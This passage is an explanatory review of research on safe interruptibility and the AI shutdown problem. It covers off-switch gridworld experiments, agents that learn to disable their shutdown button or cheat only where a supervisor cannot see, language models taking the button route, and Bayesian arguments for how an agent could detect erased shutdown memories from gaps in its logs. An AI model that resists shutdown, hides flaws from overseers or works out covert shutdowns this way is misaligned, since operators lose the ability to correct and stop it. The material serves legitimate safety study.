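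Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for a far more capable theoretical agent that no computer could run. It has a list of every deterministic world that a program could generate, adopts the first one consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that world, apart from bursts of random exploration. The agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense, with θ = 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), but they had to make it explore more often than in its original design. At the original exploration rate, θ would have had to rise as 1 − 1/log log *t*, and 38 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

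"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every learning algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, and gives policy search as a doubtful case. Policy-search methods adjust the policy directly based on the reward it earns, without relying on a table of action values.

### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested the theory on a small grid representing a warehouse. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. Its path leads through a corridor with an interruption tile. In half of all episodes, the tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

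*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) counts 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the route over the button. An agent that ignores the button therefore scores 42 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29. An agent that presses the button scores 38 every time, but the operators still want the agent to ignore the button.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy learner that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. The researchers averaged results over 15 of each learner's 20 training runs, dropping the worst five to reduce noise.

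Q-learning ignores interruptions only if it updates its estimate for the forced action rather than the one the agent proposed, so Rainbow's result depended on which estimate it updated. When the interruption holds the agent in place, the agent has proposed to move left, but the program carries out "up", which gets it nowhere. The researchers had to change their program so that Rainbow updated its estimate for "up". If it had updated "left", it would have learned that moving left from that tile often leaves it stuck, and the interruption would have become part of the task again.

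Rainbow did badly in another test for the same reason. A flask of whisky on the way to a pot of gold gives the agent 5 points, but drinking it makes the agent move at random 90 per cent of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the position after the drink by what the best policy would score from there, although it could no longer follow that policy. With a Sarsa update, Rainbow learned to walk round the flask.

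Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain both results with one model, in which something such as an operator, a safety filter or a damaged motor may change the agent's action between choice and execution. The equation that Q-learning solves contains the rewards, the way the world responds to actions, and the best next action. It has no term for the chance that an action gets changed, so its solution can't depend on that chance. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning from interruptions to any change of action, as long as the agent still tries every action in every state often enough.

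Langlois and Everitt also correct the usual explanation, that off-policy learners ignore interruptions and on-policy learners don't. Their Virtual Sarsa, which like Safe Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, is on-policy but still ignores interruptions. How an algorithm responds to interruptions depends on the quantity it ends up optimising. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, adapt to interruptions in every way that increases reward.

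They ran four learners on smaller or simplified versions of these tasks and on a new one, in which the agent chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it for real. Cheating earns one point more than honest work in both places, and the real job earns two points more than the simulated one. Before the agent starts the real job, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses three points.

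| Learner | Off switch | Whisky | Supervised job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Leaves it alone | Drinks it | Cheats in both places and gets caught (−3) |
| Virtual Sarsa | Leaves it alone | Drinks it | Cheats in both places and gets caught (−3) |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Disables it | Avoids it | Stays in the simulation and cheats there (1) |
| Evolution strategies | Disable it | Avoid it | Behave in the simulation and cheat for real (3) |

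No learner handled both the switch and the whisky correctly. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can still make Q-learning do so by recording the agent's actions differently in the two cases. If the record shows the action that the drunken agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The designer then has to know in advance which disturbances the agent should ignore and which it should learn from.

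The supervised job shows an advantage of learners that ignore oversight. Q-learning earned the least reward, but it cheated where the supervisor could see it, which exposed the flaw in the reward function. Evolution strategies earned the most by hiding the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that earned the least reward are preferable here.

Virtual Sarsa's off-switch results are less consistent than the table suggests. Late in training, its average chance of disabling the switch rose again, and individual runs alternated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed learning rate, whereas the proofs require one that shrinks.

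### An inconclusive test with a cart and a pole

Richard Möhn ran an informal test on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a learner balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In the interrupted version, the episode ends with a reward of 0 whenever the cart moves more than 1.0 units to the right of centre. If interruptions influence the learner, the cart should spend more of its time on the left.

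In a first notebook, Möhn concluded that interruptions noticeably affected both Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa. Armstrong then found a flaw in the counting. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line, come back and add more time steps on the permitted side, while an interrupted cart's episode ended as soon as it crossed. The two could therefore look different even if they behaved identically up to the line. Möhn, commenting as rmoehn, reported that with this corrected, it was no longer obvious that interruptions pushed the cart to the left.

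His second notebook uses ten times as much data, with at least 156 rounds of 200 episodes for each combination of learner and environment. It discards everything after the first crossing. The cart's average position for Q-learning was −0.160 with interruptions and −0.074 without them. For Sarsa, it was −0.116 with interruptions and −0.056 without them. Both averages were further left with interruptions, but by less than a fifth of the spread in the cart's position. Möhn wrote that he had "ended up with more questions than answers". He also found sudden jumps in the data that he couldn't explain, and listed his own programming and thinking errors among the possible causes.

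Even a clear shift would not have contradicted the theorem. Möhn's interruptions end the episode and cut off all later reward. Q-learning records that loss as a consequence of pushing the cart right. The interruptions do not force an action, and no schedule controls how often they take effect. Möhn knew this and suggested repeating the experiment with Orseau and Armstrong's scheme.

### Covering the interruption with a simulation

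In Riedl and Harrison's method, the learner's data contain no interruptions, so it doesn't need to ignore them. When someone presses their modified button, software inside the robot disconnects the learner from the sensors and motors and connects it to a virtual copy of the robot's surroundings. The learner keeps working and collecting rewards in the copy while the operator steers the physical robot out of danger by remote control.

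They consider and reject several simpler fixes. Switching off learning during an interruption does not help if the trial still brings in less reward overall. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors doesn't work either. If the robot happens to lock a door and its trials then last longer, it may learn to lock the door without ever detecting a button. Compensating the agent for its lost reward is difficult because the right amount is hard to calculate.

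The simulated task has to be as hard as the real one. If it is harder, the agent may learn that the button is bad for it, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted.

Returning the agent to the real world causes a further problem, because the operator may have left the robot far from its work and the agent would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore return it in two phases. First they copy the agent. One copy steers the physical robot back to work without learning, while the other continues to work and learn in the simulation. When the physical robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the software transfers what the simulated copy has learned to the robot and deletes that copy. Returning any earlier would attach a lower reward to the last simulated state, and this loss could eventually make disabling the button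 look worthwhile.

They tested the method with Q-learning on a small grid. The agent gets 10 points for every step it spends on a blue cell, which stands for its task, and loses a point for every step elsewhere. A simulated human walks round the grid and sometimes steps on the button, which triggers a remote control that moves the agent away from the blue cell. The agent can disable the button by going to its cell and using a special action. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

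Since a step away from the blue cell costs 11 points compared with a step on it, the totals can be converted into steps away from work, as the agent's own data record them:

| Set-up | Reward in a trial | Recorded steps away from work | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Interruptions begin after training | 5,655 | 395 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | 5 | Yes |
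| Interruptions covered by the simulation | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Simulation, but immediate return | 9,758 | 22 | No |

The agent that learned to disable the button took two extra steps to do so and avoided hundreds of steps of interruption. The agent that met interruptions only after training lost over 40 per cent of its reward but did nothing about it, because it had never learned that the button reduces its reward. As long as such an agent has stopped learning, it is as harmless as the one with the simulation and much simpler to build. The simulation is meant for agents that keep learning while in use.

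With the simulation, the agent recorded a perfect score, although the physical robot spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back. The trial would have earned about 7,070 points if scored by the robot's actual position, compared with 9,945 for the agent that disabled the button.

The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because the agent without the two-phase return could have gained 187 points per trial by disabling the button but failed to discover this in 10,000 trials. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for steps away from work, this agent again disabled the button, doing so every time and earning 9,970. They explain that Q-learning passes part of a high value on to neighbouring cells, so the button has to be some distance from the task. With the two-phase return, the agent left the button alone in this layout too.

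Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the full method always works. Their task has only one source of reward, and the robot can easily find its way back to it. The two-phase return requires an agent that has already learned enough to get back to its highest-reward state. A grid is also trivial to simulate perfectly, unlike a street seen through a camera. They assume that the agent cannot inspect or change the circuits and code that connect it to its sensors. If it can, they write, "no safety guarantees are possible".

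Riedl and Harrison's agent is easy to fool because it has no memory. When the simulation ends, the agent may jump from one place to another in a single step, but Q-learning uses only the current state, so it doesn't detect that the jump is unusual. An agent that learns how the world works would record a small chance of such jumps, which Riedl and Harrison expect it to treat as noise if interruptions are rare. An agent that keeps notes would have better evidence, because after an interruption its notes would list finished work that nobody can find.

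### Agents that already know what a switch does

These results all concern what an agent learns from being interrupted. They don't show what an agent will do if it already understands off switches and can plan around them. Such an agent doesn't need to experience interruptions to plan around them, so there is no learned effect for a different update rule or a simulation to correct.

Orseau and Armstrong's theoretical agent doesn't answer this objection, even though it plans and considers every computable world, because it calculates the value of a plan on the assumption that it will carry out the actions it chooses. The override is part of the agent, not the world it models, so the agent never plans for it. Langlois and Everitt describe this kind of design as intentionally blinding agents to certain properties of their environment. A language model exposed to text about off switches and its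 own operators doesn't have this blind spot unless someone finds a way to create one.

Two recent studies gave the off-switch gridworld to language models as text, with different amounts of explanation. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, showed four models the grid and the available moves but told them nothing about the goal, the rewards or the interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best safety score, 41.27, close to the 42 points for the direct route. Its reasoning showed that it got this score because it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, got stuck, and concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

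The low scores in this study don't show resistance either. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −46 and GPT-5-mini −18, whereas a model that pressed the button and went to the goal would have scored about 38. Models with scores this low mostly failed to reach the goal. Leike and colleagues had warned that their safety score, which counts only the reward from uninterrupted episodes, is an imperfect measure of safe interruptibility. Pressing the button changes the score by just 4 points, while getting lost lowers it far more.

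Gallego told the models the layout and how the cells work, without mentioning safety. Each model had to write out its whole route in one go. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the longer route over the button when it had a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently and no memory of earlier episodes. The description alone was enough to produce this behavior, since the model had no interruptions to learn from and no record to erase. The evidence is thin, with three repetitions of a few episodes each, and Gemini 3 Flash rarely pressed the button under the same conditions.

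Claude stopped pressing the button when Gallego added a memory. After each batch of episodes, the model received a one-bit warning for every step on the button and wrote itself rules for the next batch. It then took the direct route and accepted the risk of interruption. One of these rules describes the button's cell as a hazard and the interruption tile as safe. That rule applies to one cell of one grid, so a model that follows it may still disable a switch that looks different.

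## Does forgetting remove the incentive to avoid shutdown?

An agent that can read about off switches may plan around one even if it has never been interrupted. Erasing its memory can still remove the warning that a particular shutdown is coming. To determine whether losing that information also gives the agent less reason to disable the switch, we need a more precise definition of an incentive than a higher average score for staying on. Researchers have one based on a diagram of the agent's situation.

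### Control and response

A causal influence diagram is a graph with a node for each of the agent's decisions, one for its goal, and others for whatever else matters. Arrows show causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it makes that decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an agent could have reason to do if it pursues its goal as well as possible.

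Consider an agent whose operators may be planning to shut it down. If they are, they send an email about it, and the agent reads the email before deciding whether to disable the switch. That decision affects whether the shutdown happens, and the shutdown affects how much of its task the agent completes. The diagram contains two chains:

operators' plan → warning → agent's decision

agent's decision → shutdown → task

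Two more arrows run directly from the plan to the shutdown and from the decision to the task, because disabling the switch takes effort.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on an event if its influence on that event makes a difference to its goal. To test for one, take the agent's best policy and work out the score it expects. Then change the event to what it would have been under some other decision *d*, but leave every other effect of the agent's actual decision as it was. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed,

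E[score, with the event as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[score].

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision through the event to the goal. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), explains why the path has to start at the decision. A previous definition required only that the agent would benefit from controlling the event, so it included events that no agent could feasibly bring about.

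A *response incentive* concerns influence in the other direction, from an event to the agent's decision. An agent responds to an event if changing the event would, in some circumstances, change the agent's decision. It has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds. This requires a path from the event to the decision that carries information useful for the goal.

Erasing the warning removes the arrow from the warning to the decision. That arrow was the only route from the operators' plan to the agent's decision, so the agent can no longer respond to the plan. The chain from the decision through the shutdown to the task never included the warning, so the erasure leaves that chain intact.

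Everitt and colleagues give two examples that show when removing information is the right fix. In the first, a university predicts applicants' grades using their high school. Applicants' race partly determines which school they attended, so the best predictions respond to race. That response is itself the university's concern, so removing high school from the inputs solves the problem. In the second, a program recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may learn to push users towards strong emotions, because emotional users click more predictably. Here the designers change the goal instead, rewarding the program for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The program then gains nothing by changing those opinions.

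Disabling an off switch is like manipulating the users. In both cases, the operators object to the agent interfering with its shutdown, and erasing a warning from the agent's memory addresses a different problem.

Operators want an agent to respond to a shutdown request. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models the shutdown problem with two decisions by the agent, one before the human's request and one after it. The agent can use the first to influence whether the human asks, and the second to obey or not. A good design removes the incentive to control the request and keeps the incentive to respond to it. If an operator erased the request from what the agent could observe, the agent could no longer obey it, but might still have reason to stop people from asking.

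According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a missing path in the diagram proves that an incentive is absent, but an existing path proves only that there could be one. The influence an arrow represents may be too weak to matter, so we need numbers to find out what erasure does to behaviour.

### A switch that costs 0.1 to disable

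A hypothetical agent receives a reward of 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if the operators shut it down first. Before starting work, it can disable the shutdown switch for a penalty of 0.1, which leaves it with 0.9 whatever the operators do. The operators plan a shutdown in a fraction *p* of runs, and the agent knows *p*.

Suppose a warning arrives before every shutdown and at no other time. A warned agent gets 0 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.9 if it disables it, so it disables it. Without a warning, the agent gets 1 for leaving the switch alone and 0.9 for disabling it, so it leaves it alone. The agent disables the switch in the fraction *p* of runs in which it is warned.

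Now the operator erases the warning. All runs look the same to the agent, and it compares

leaving the switch: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

disabling the switch: 0.9

It disables the switch in every run where *p* is above 0.1 and in none where *p* is below 0.1. The last column of the table is for an agent that wrongly believes nobody will ever shut it down.

| Actual chance of shutdown | Disables the switch with the warning | With the warning erased | Believing *p* = 0 |
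|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | In 5% of runs | Never | Never |
| 0.3 | In 30% of runs | Always | Never |

At *p* = 0.05, erasure eliminates resistance. At *p* = 0.3, it more than triples resistance, because the agent can no longer tell dangerous runs from safe ones and so takes precautions in all of them.

Erasing the warning spreads the agent's incentive to prevent shutdown evenly over the runs without changing the average. If the agent lost nothing by disabling the switch, it would gain 1 when warned and nothing when unwarned, for an average of *p*. With the warning erased, it would expect to gain *p* in every run. At *p* = 0.05 that gain is smaller than what the agent loses by disabling the switch, and at *p* = 0.3 it is larger.

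The formal definition gives the same result. With *p* at 0.05 and no warning, the agent leaves the switch alone and expects a score of 0.95. If we change only whether shutdown happens, setting it to what it would have been with the switch disabled, and deduct nothing for disabling it, the expected score is 1. Because the two scores differ, the agent has a control incentive, even though it never acts on it.

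An operator who erases only part of the warning can face more resistance than one who erases nothing. Suppose *p* is still 0.05, but deleting the email leaves a hint, such as an unusual gap in the agent's schedule. The hint appears before 80 per cent of shutdowns, but also in 20 per cent of the other runs. In a thousand runs, the agent sees it 40 times when a shutdown is coming and 190 times when none is. When the agent sees the hint, the probability of a shutdown is therefore 40/230, or about 17 per cent, which is high enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile. The agent therefore resists in all 230 of those runs, or 23 per cent of the total, compared with 5 per cent when it could read the email.

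The agent would also benefit from getting the warning back. At *p* = 0.05 its average score is 0.995 with the warning and 0.95 without, and at *p* = 0.3 the figures are 0.97 and 0.9. In the terms of *Agent Incentives*, the warning has positive value of information, meaning that an agent with access to it would use it and score higher. The same is true of race for the university's predictor once the high school has been removed from its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that the predictor may regain access by accident, through another input correlated with race. An agent on a company's computers has many inputs correlated with the warning, including calendars and server logs. It may also look for such inputs, or save a copy of the warning if it foresees the erasure.

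### Absent, outweighed or masked

An agent that leaves its switch alone may do so for quite different reasons, and its behaviour on an ordinary day won't reveal which.

An agent that doesn't resist shutdown may have no incentive to, meaning that preventing shutdown wouldn't raise its score even if doing so carried no penalty. The incentive may also be present but outweighed. At *p* = 0.05, for example, the agent with no warning would gain 0.05 from preventing shutdowns but lose 0.1 by doing so. Or a false belief may mask the incentive. An agent that believes *p* is 0 when it is really 0.3 could raise its average score from 0.7 to 0.9 by disabling the switch, but it expects to score 1 by leaving the switch alone.

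| Incentive | Actual gain from a free way to prevent shutdown | Gain the agent expects | What could make it resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 | A change in its goal |
| Outweighed | 0.05 | 0.05 | A warning, a higher *p* or a cheaper way to disable the switch |
| Masked | 0.3 | 0 | The truth about *p* |

A tester could expose an outweighed incentive by offering the agent a way to disable the switch with almost no downside. This would not expose a masked incentive, because an agent with a masked incentive sees no benefit in disabling the switch. To expose that incentive too, the tester has to tell the agent the truth about shutdown and make sure the agent believes it.

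Whether a masked incentive counts as an incentive depends on whose diagram we use. If we draw the world as the agent sees it, disabling the switch makes no difference, because there is no shutdown to prevent. One could therefore argue that the agent has no incentive to disable it, and this diagram correctly predicts what the agent will do today. The operators' diagram, with the real value of *p*, predicts what the agent will do once it finds out about the shutdown. That makes the operators' diagram more important for a safety measure that has to keep working when the agent learns something new.

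Erasing memory can leave the incentive outweighed or masked, depending on what the operator removes. If the agent loses a single warning but still knows how often shutdowns happen, it goes back to that general estimate, and whether it resists depends on whether *p* is above or below what the agent gives up by disabling the switch. If the operator also removes every trace of past shutdowns, the agent may come to believe that shutdowns don't happen, as in the last column of the earlier table. The agent's goal doesn't change in either case, so the incentive is still there.

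Thornley gives several reasons for not relying on false beliefs. It may be hard to instil one reliably, and the agent may discover the truth after deployment. Even if it doesn't, the false belief can distort its other beliefs. For example, an agent certain that shutdown is impossible may notice that the laws of physics, as it understands them, allow it. Since it won't give up that certainty, it has to change its beliefs about physics. The same problem can arise in more ordinary situations, such as when the agent finds hours missing from its logs and has to explain them without believing it was shut down.

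Learners that ignore interruptions have a similar weakness. A blind spot keeps Q-learning from avoiding interruptions, but a generally intelligent system probably wouldn't share it, according to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article on the shutdown problem.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

To remove the incentive, designers have to change what the agent is trying to achieve. The oldest proposal is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong introduced in a 2010 technical report. It adds a compensating term to the agent's utility function, so that a run that ends in shutdown scores as well as one that doesn't.

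In the example, the designers could make a shutdown worth 1, the same as a finished task. Leaving the switch alone then scores

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 1 = 1,

and disabling it scores 0.9. The agent leaves it alone at any value of *p*, with or without a warning. Changing only the shutdown makes no difference to the score, so there is no control incentive left.

With these numbers, any amount between 0.9 and 1.1 is safe. At 0.8, a warned agent would rather disable the switch and keep 0.9. At 1.2, an agent that could bring about its own shutdown by giving up 0.1 would do so. Soares and colleagues note that the margin for error shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering with the switch.

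A fixed amount also goes out of date. They mention an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, so that it could now achieve far more by staying on. If our agent's task becomes worth 2, a warned agent compares a compensation of 1 with the 1.9 it can get by disabling the switch. The designers therefore let the compensation depend on what the agent has done. For an action *a*, it is

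*f*(*a*) = E[normal score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*].

The normal score is the value of the ordinary task, and the shutdown score measures how well the agent shuts down after a press. Adding *f*(*a*) gives the agent the normal score it would have expected without a press, minus the shutdown score it expects after one. Whatever action it takes, the agent then expects the same total with or without a press, so it has no reason to sacrifice any of its score to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then it has already taken action *a* and *f*(*a*) is fixed, so its next actions affect only the shutdown score.

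Soares and colleagues also prove that before the button's state is known, the agent with the compensating term acts exactly like one that pursues the normal score and believes nobody will press the button. It therefore behaves the same way as the agent with the masked incentive. Unlike that agent, it knows the real value of *p*, and nothing it reads about its switch will change its behaviour.

The resemblance also leads to the main objection. An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button useful. Soares and colleagues imagine it starting a construction project and writing the software that controls the heavy machinery. The agent won't do even the little extra work needed to make the machines stop on a shutdown command. Lowering the shutdown score for machines that keep running after a press doesn't change this, because the compensation rises by the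 same amount. So the agent will let itself be shut down, but the machines will keep running.

Another problem is called managing the news. In one example, an agent is about to watch a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent judges its options by what happens if the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button always means heads. Building the arm therefore scores 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

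A later version, causal indifference, avoids much of this criticism. Carey and Everitt describe it as scoring each plan as if something outside the agent's control set the instruction. The agent can't influence such an instruction, so it gains nothing from trying. It must still prepare for both possible instructions, and a plan with machines that ignore the button now scores badly in the case where the instruction is to shut down. The arm should lose its appeal too, since this assumption breaks the link between the coin and the button. However, Carey and Everitt find that the agent still has no incentive to inform the human properly, so people may leave it running because they don't know what it is doing. Arbital also reports a suspicion that under a proposal of this type, the agent might misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world.

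A reader's comment under the Arbital article makes a more basic objection, that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking something like intellectual humility. The commenter had understood the aim to be an agent that accepts correction because it has that humility. If so, the criticism applies even more to memory erasure, which leaves the agent wanting to keep running and removes only the opportunity to act on that desire.

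### Preferring only between runs of equal length

Thornley's proposal leaves out the compensation. It would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Having no preference between two runs of different lengths here means that the agent would choose at random if it had to pick one.

In the example, call a run short if the operators shut the agent down before it finishes, and long otherwise. Assume, more realistically than before, that disabling the switch greatly reduces the chance of a short run but doesn't eliminate it. The agent then compares its options separately for each length:

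| | Score in a short run | Score in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 1 |
| Disable the switch | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Leaving the switch alone is better by 0.1 in both columns. An ordinary maximiser would accept that loss to move from the left-hand column to the right-hand one. Thornley's agent has no preference between the columns and won't accept a loss to move between them, so it leaves the switch alone whether *p* is 0.05, 0.3 or, after a warning, 0.99.

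Thornley compares this to a customer in an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel decides the flavour. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. This principle applies to competent choice in general, and Thornley expects training to instil it anyway, because an agent that pays to shift the odds between outcomes its user considers equally good wastes the user's money.

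Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between runs of different lengths would not resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent is never certain how long a run will last. Whatever it does, it should assign every length at least a small probability, so the comparison in the table applies. The argument depends on resistance using up resources that the agent could have put toward its goals. If disabling the switch used none, the two rows would be identical and the agent might resist or not. Thornley thinks this will seldom happen, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power. The exceptions include accidents, such as the agent building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Several separate switches would guard against that.

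The main objection is that an agent with no interest in how long it runs will be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent that makes money for its user can work for $1, with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. If it keeps running, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. But stealing earns $1 more than working whether the run is short or long, so the agent steals.

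Thornley replies that this agent will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about the law as well as money and start it again, as many times as necessary. This is much better than an agent that gets one thing wrong and then resists shutdown. But the reply works only if people can live with whatever the agent does before it is shut down. They can live with a $2 theft, but it is easy to think of acts they couldn't live with.

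Like the compensated agent, Thornley's agent can have reasons to manage the news. For example, it may build a robot in advance that will resist on its behalf if a coin lands heads. Thornley thinks the resources such arrangements require will usually deter the agent, and that when they don't, the arrangement requiring the fewest resources will usually be obvious enough for people to notice in time.

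Thornley's agent plans differently from the compensated one. Utility indifference makes an agent act as if it won't be shut down, so it will put effort into long projects even when it is almost certain to be switched off before they produce any benefit. Thornley's agent acts as if it can't change the chance of a shutdown. Its designers can choose how much weight it gives to runs of each length, so they can make it plan for an early end.

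The training method also uses forgetting, but for a different purpose. The agent goes through many runs and gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length. It can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random. Forgetting shapes the agent's preferences during training, but once it has them, the proposal doesn't need it to be ignorant of anything. Thornley reports that the method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents. The open question, as with any trained preference, is whether these preferences would carry over to a far more capable agent in situations unlike its training.

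### Agents that want to be off

A designer can also reverse the incentive. If a shutdown were worth 2 to our agent and the task 1, it would never disable the switch and would only use it to shut itself down. Conitzer discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being off and the secondary goal of doing a useful task. The system runs in an inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with the shutdown button outside it. The designers deliberately make this sandbox weak enough that a system with any worrying ability could escape. For example, visiting a public website could trigger the shutdown. A system without dangerous abilities can't reach the button, so it works on its task instead.

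Conitzer offers this as a failsafe to combine with other measures and lists several ways it could go wrong. The system might choose a destructive way to get itself shut down. Its owners might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until it no longer serves its purpose. Or people might depend on the system for years before it finds the button.

### When a masked incentive may be enough

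All these alternatives require control over what an agent wants, which developers don't reliably have, whereas an operator can already erase a file. Erasure can be justified even if the incentive remains, provided the agent is less likely to act on it while the erasure lasts.

In this example, erasure helps most when the operators also make the switch harder to disable, with better locks or closer monitoring, so that the agent loses more reward by disabling it. An agent that gets a reliable warning will disable the switch unless the loss exceeds 1, the full value of its task. An agent without the warning stops once the loss exceeds *p*. At *p* = 0.3 and a loss of 0.1, the warned agent disables the switch in 30 per cent of runs and the agent without a warning always does, so erasure alone makes resistance more frequent. Raising the loss to 0.35 doesn't change the warned agent's behaviour,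 but the agent without a warning then never disables the switch.

Operators can also keep *p* low by rarely shutting agents down mid-task. But the agent's own estimate is what matters, and it can rise without a warning. For example, an agent that notices it has just deleted a customer's database may conclude that somebody will soon want to switch it off.

If an agent has limited ability, the masked incentive may never show in its behavior. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues observe that goals of this kind matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. A box-sorting program that can't read a weather log won't work out what its operators do when it rains. But Everitt and colleagues also warn against assuming that an agent needs sophisticated reasoning about causes to exploit an opportunity, because competence often comes before understanding. The warehouse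 robot, for example, learned to stay indoors without knowing what a shutdown was.

The longer an agent with a false belief about shutdown runs, the more likely it is to discover the truth. If it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any hour, the chance is about 8 per cent over an eight-hour job and 99.9 per cent over a month of continuous running. Erasure is therefore better suited to short jobs that start from a clean state than to an agent that runs for months and keeps notes. Running more agents also raises the chance that at least one finds out. If a thousand copies each have a 1 per cent chance of finding out during their jobs, about ten will, and if the copies can exchange messages, ten may be enough to inform the rest.

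Soares and colleagues argue against safeguards that only hold an agent back. If a toaster design is going to burn the bread, they write, nobody fixes it by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They mainly criticise penalties for bad behaviour. An agent that would gain from deceiving its operators, but is penalised for deception, has a reason to search for deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They consider this search dangerous even if everyone expects it to fail.

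This argument has less force against a masked incentive than against a penalty, because an agent that believes nobody will shut it down has no reason to look for ways to prevent shutdown. But this protection ends abruptly when the agent learns that it may be shut down. A penalty would still apply at that point, whereas an agent whose only safeguard was the false belief will start resisting whenever doing so serves its goals, with all its abilities intact and its operators still relying on its ignorance.

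## What does an agent believe and do when it knows its memory is erased?

It is hard to keep an agent believing something false about shutdown if it knows about the erasure, and operators may be unable to keep the erasure secret. Language models are trained on plenty of writing about deleted logs and restored backups, and the agent may work with documents that include the company's own rules for deleting records.

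### Working out what is missing

Suppose an agent works in episodes, and its operators restart it after every shutdown. It considers two worlds equally likely. In the risky world, each episode has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a shutdown, and in the safe world none does. The agent remembers 20 episodes, all without a shutdown.

A naive agent takes its memories at face value. Twenty quiet episodes in a row are certain in the safe world and have a probability of 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, in the risky one. The naive agent therefore puts the probability of the risky world at

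0.12 / (0.12 + 1) ≈ 0.11.

Now suppose the agent knows that the operators delete every episode that ends in a shutdown. It would remember only quiet episodes in either world, so its memories don't help it tell the two apart, and it still gives each a 50 per cent chance. Then it sees from a clock that 22 episodes have passed. Two are missing from its memory, which can't happen in the safe world, so it is certain that it is in the risky one. If the clock had shown 20 episodes, none would be missing and the naive answer would be correct.

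| What the agent knows | Belief in the risky world | Expected chance of shutdown in the next episode |
|---|---|---|
| Its 20 memories only | 11% | 1.1% |
| Also that operators delete shutdowns | 50% | 5% |
| Also that 22 episodes have passed | 100% | 10% |

In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.1, 10 per cent was the point at which disabling the switch began to pay.

Operators could hide the gaps by deleting some ordinary episodes as well. If they delete one in twenty at random, the agent should expect about one missing episode out of 22 in the safe world and about three in the risky world. Finding two missing is then almost no evidence either way, and the agent's probability for the risky world is 51 per cent. But this works only if the operators delete enough ordinary episodes, which means losing useful experience. If they delete only one in a hundred, the same two gaps raise the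 probability to about 94 per cent.

### An agent that can't remember dying

An agent can become too confident of its safety even if nobody touches its memory. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable world, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In the paper, death is the point after which the agent makes no more observations and takes no more actions.

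Whenever AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, its belief provably shifts from the true, risky world towards a version without the risk. If it keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step falls towards zero, whatever the real chance is. Only its own death could count as evidence against the safe version, and it can't learn from that.

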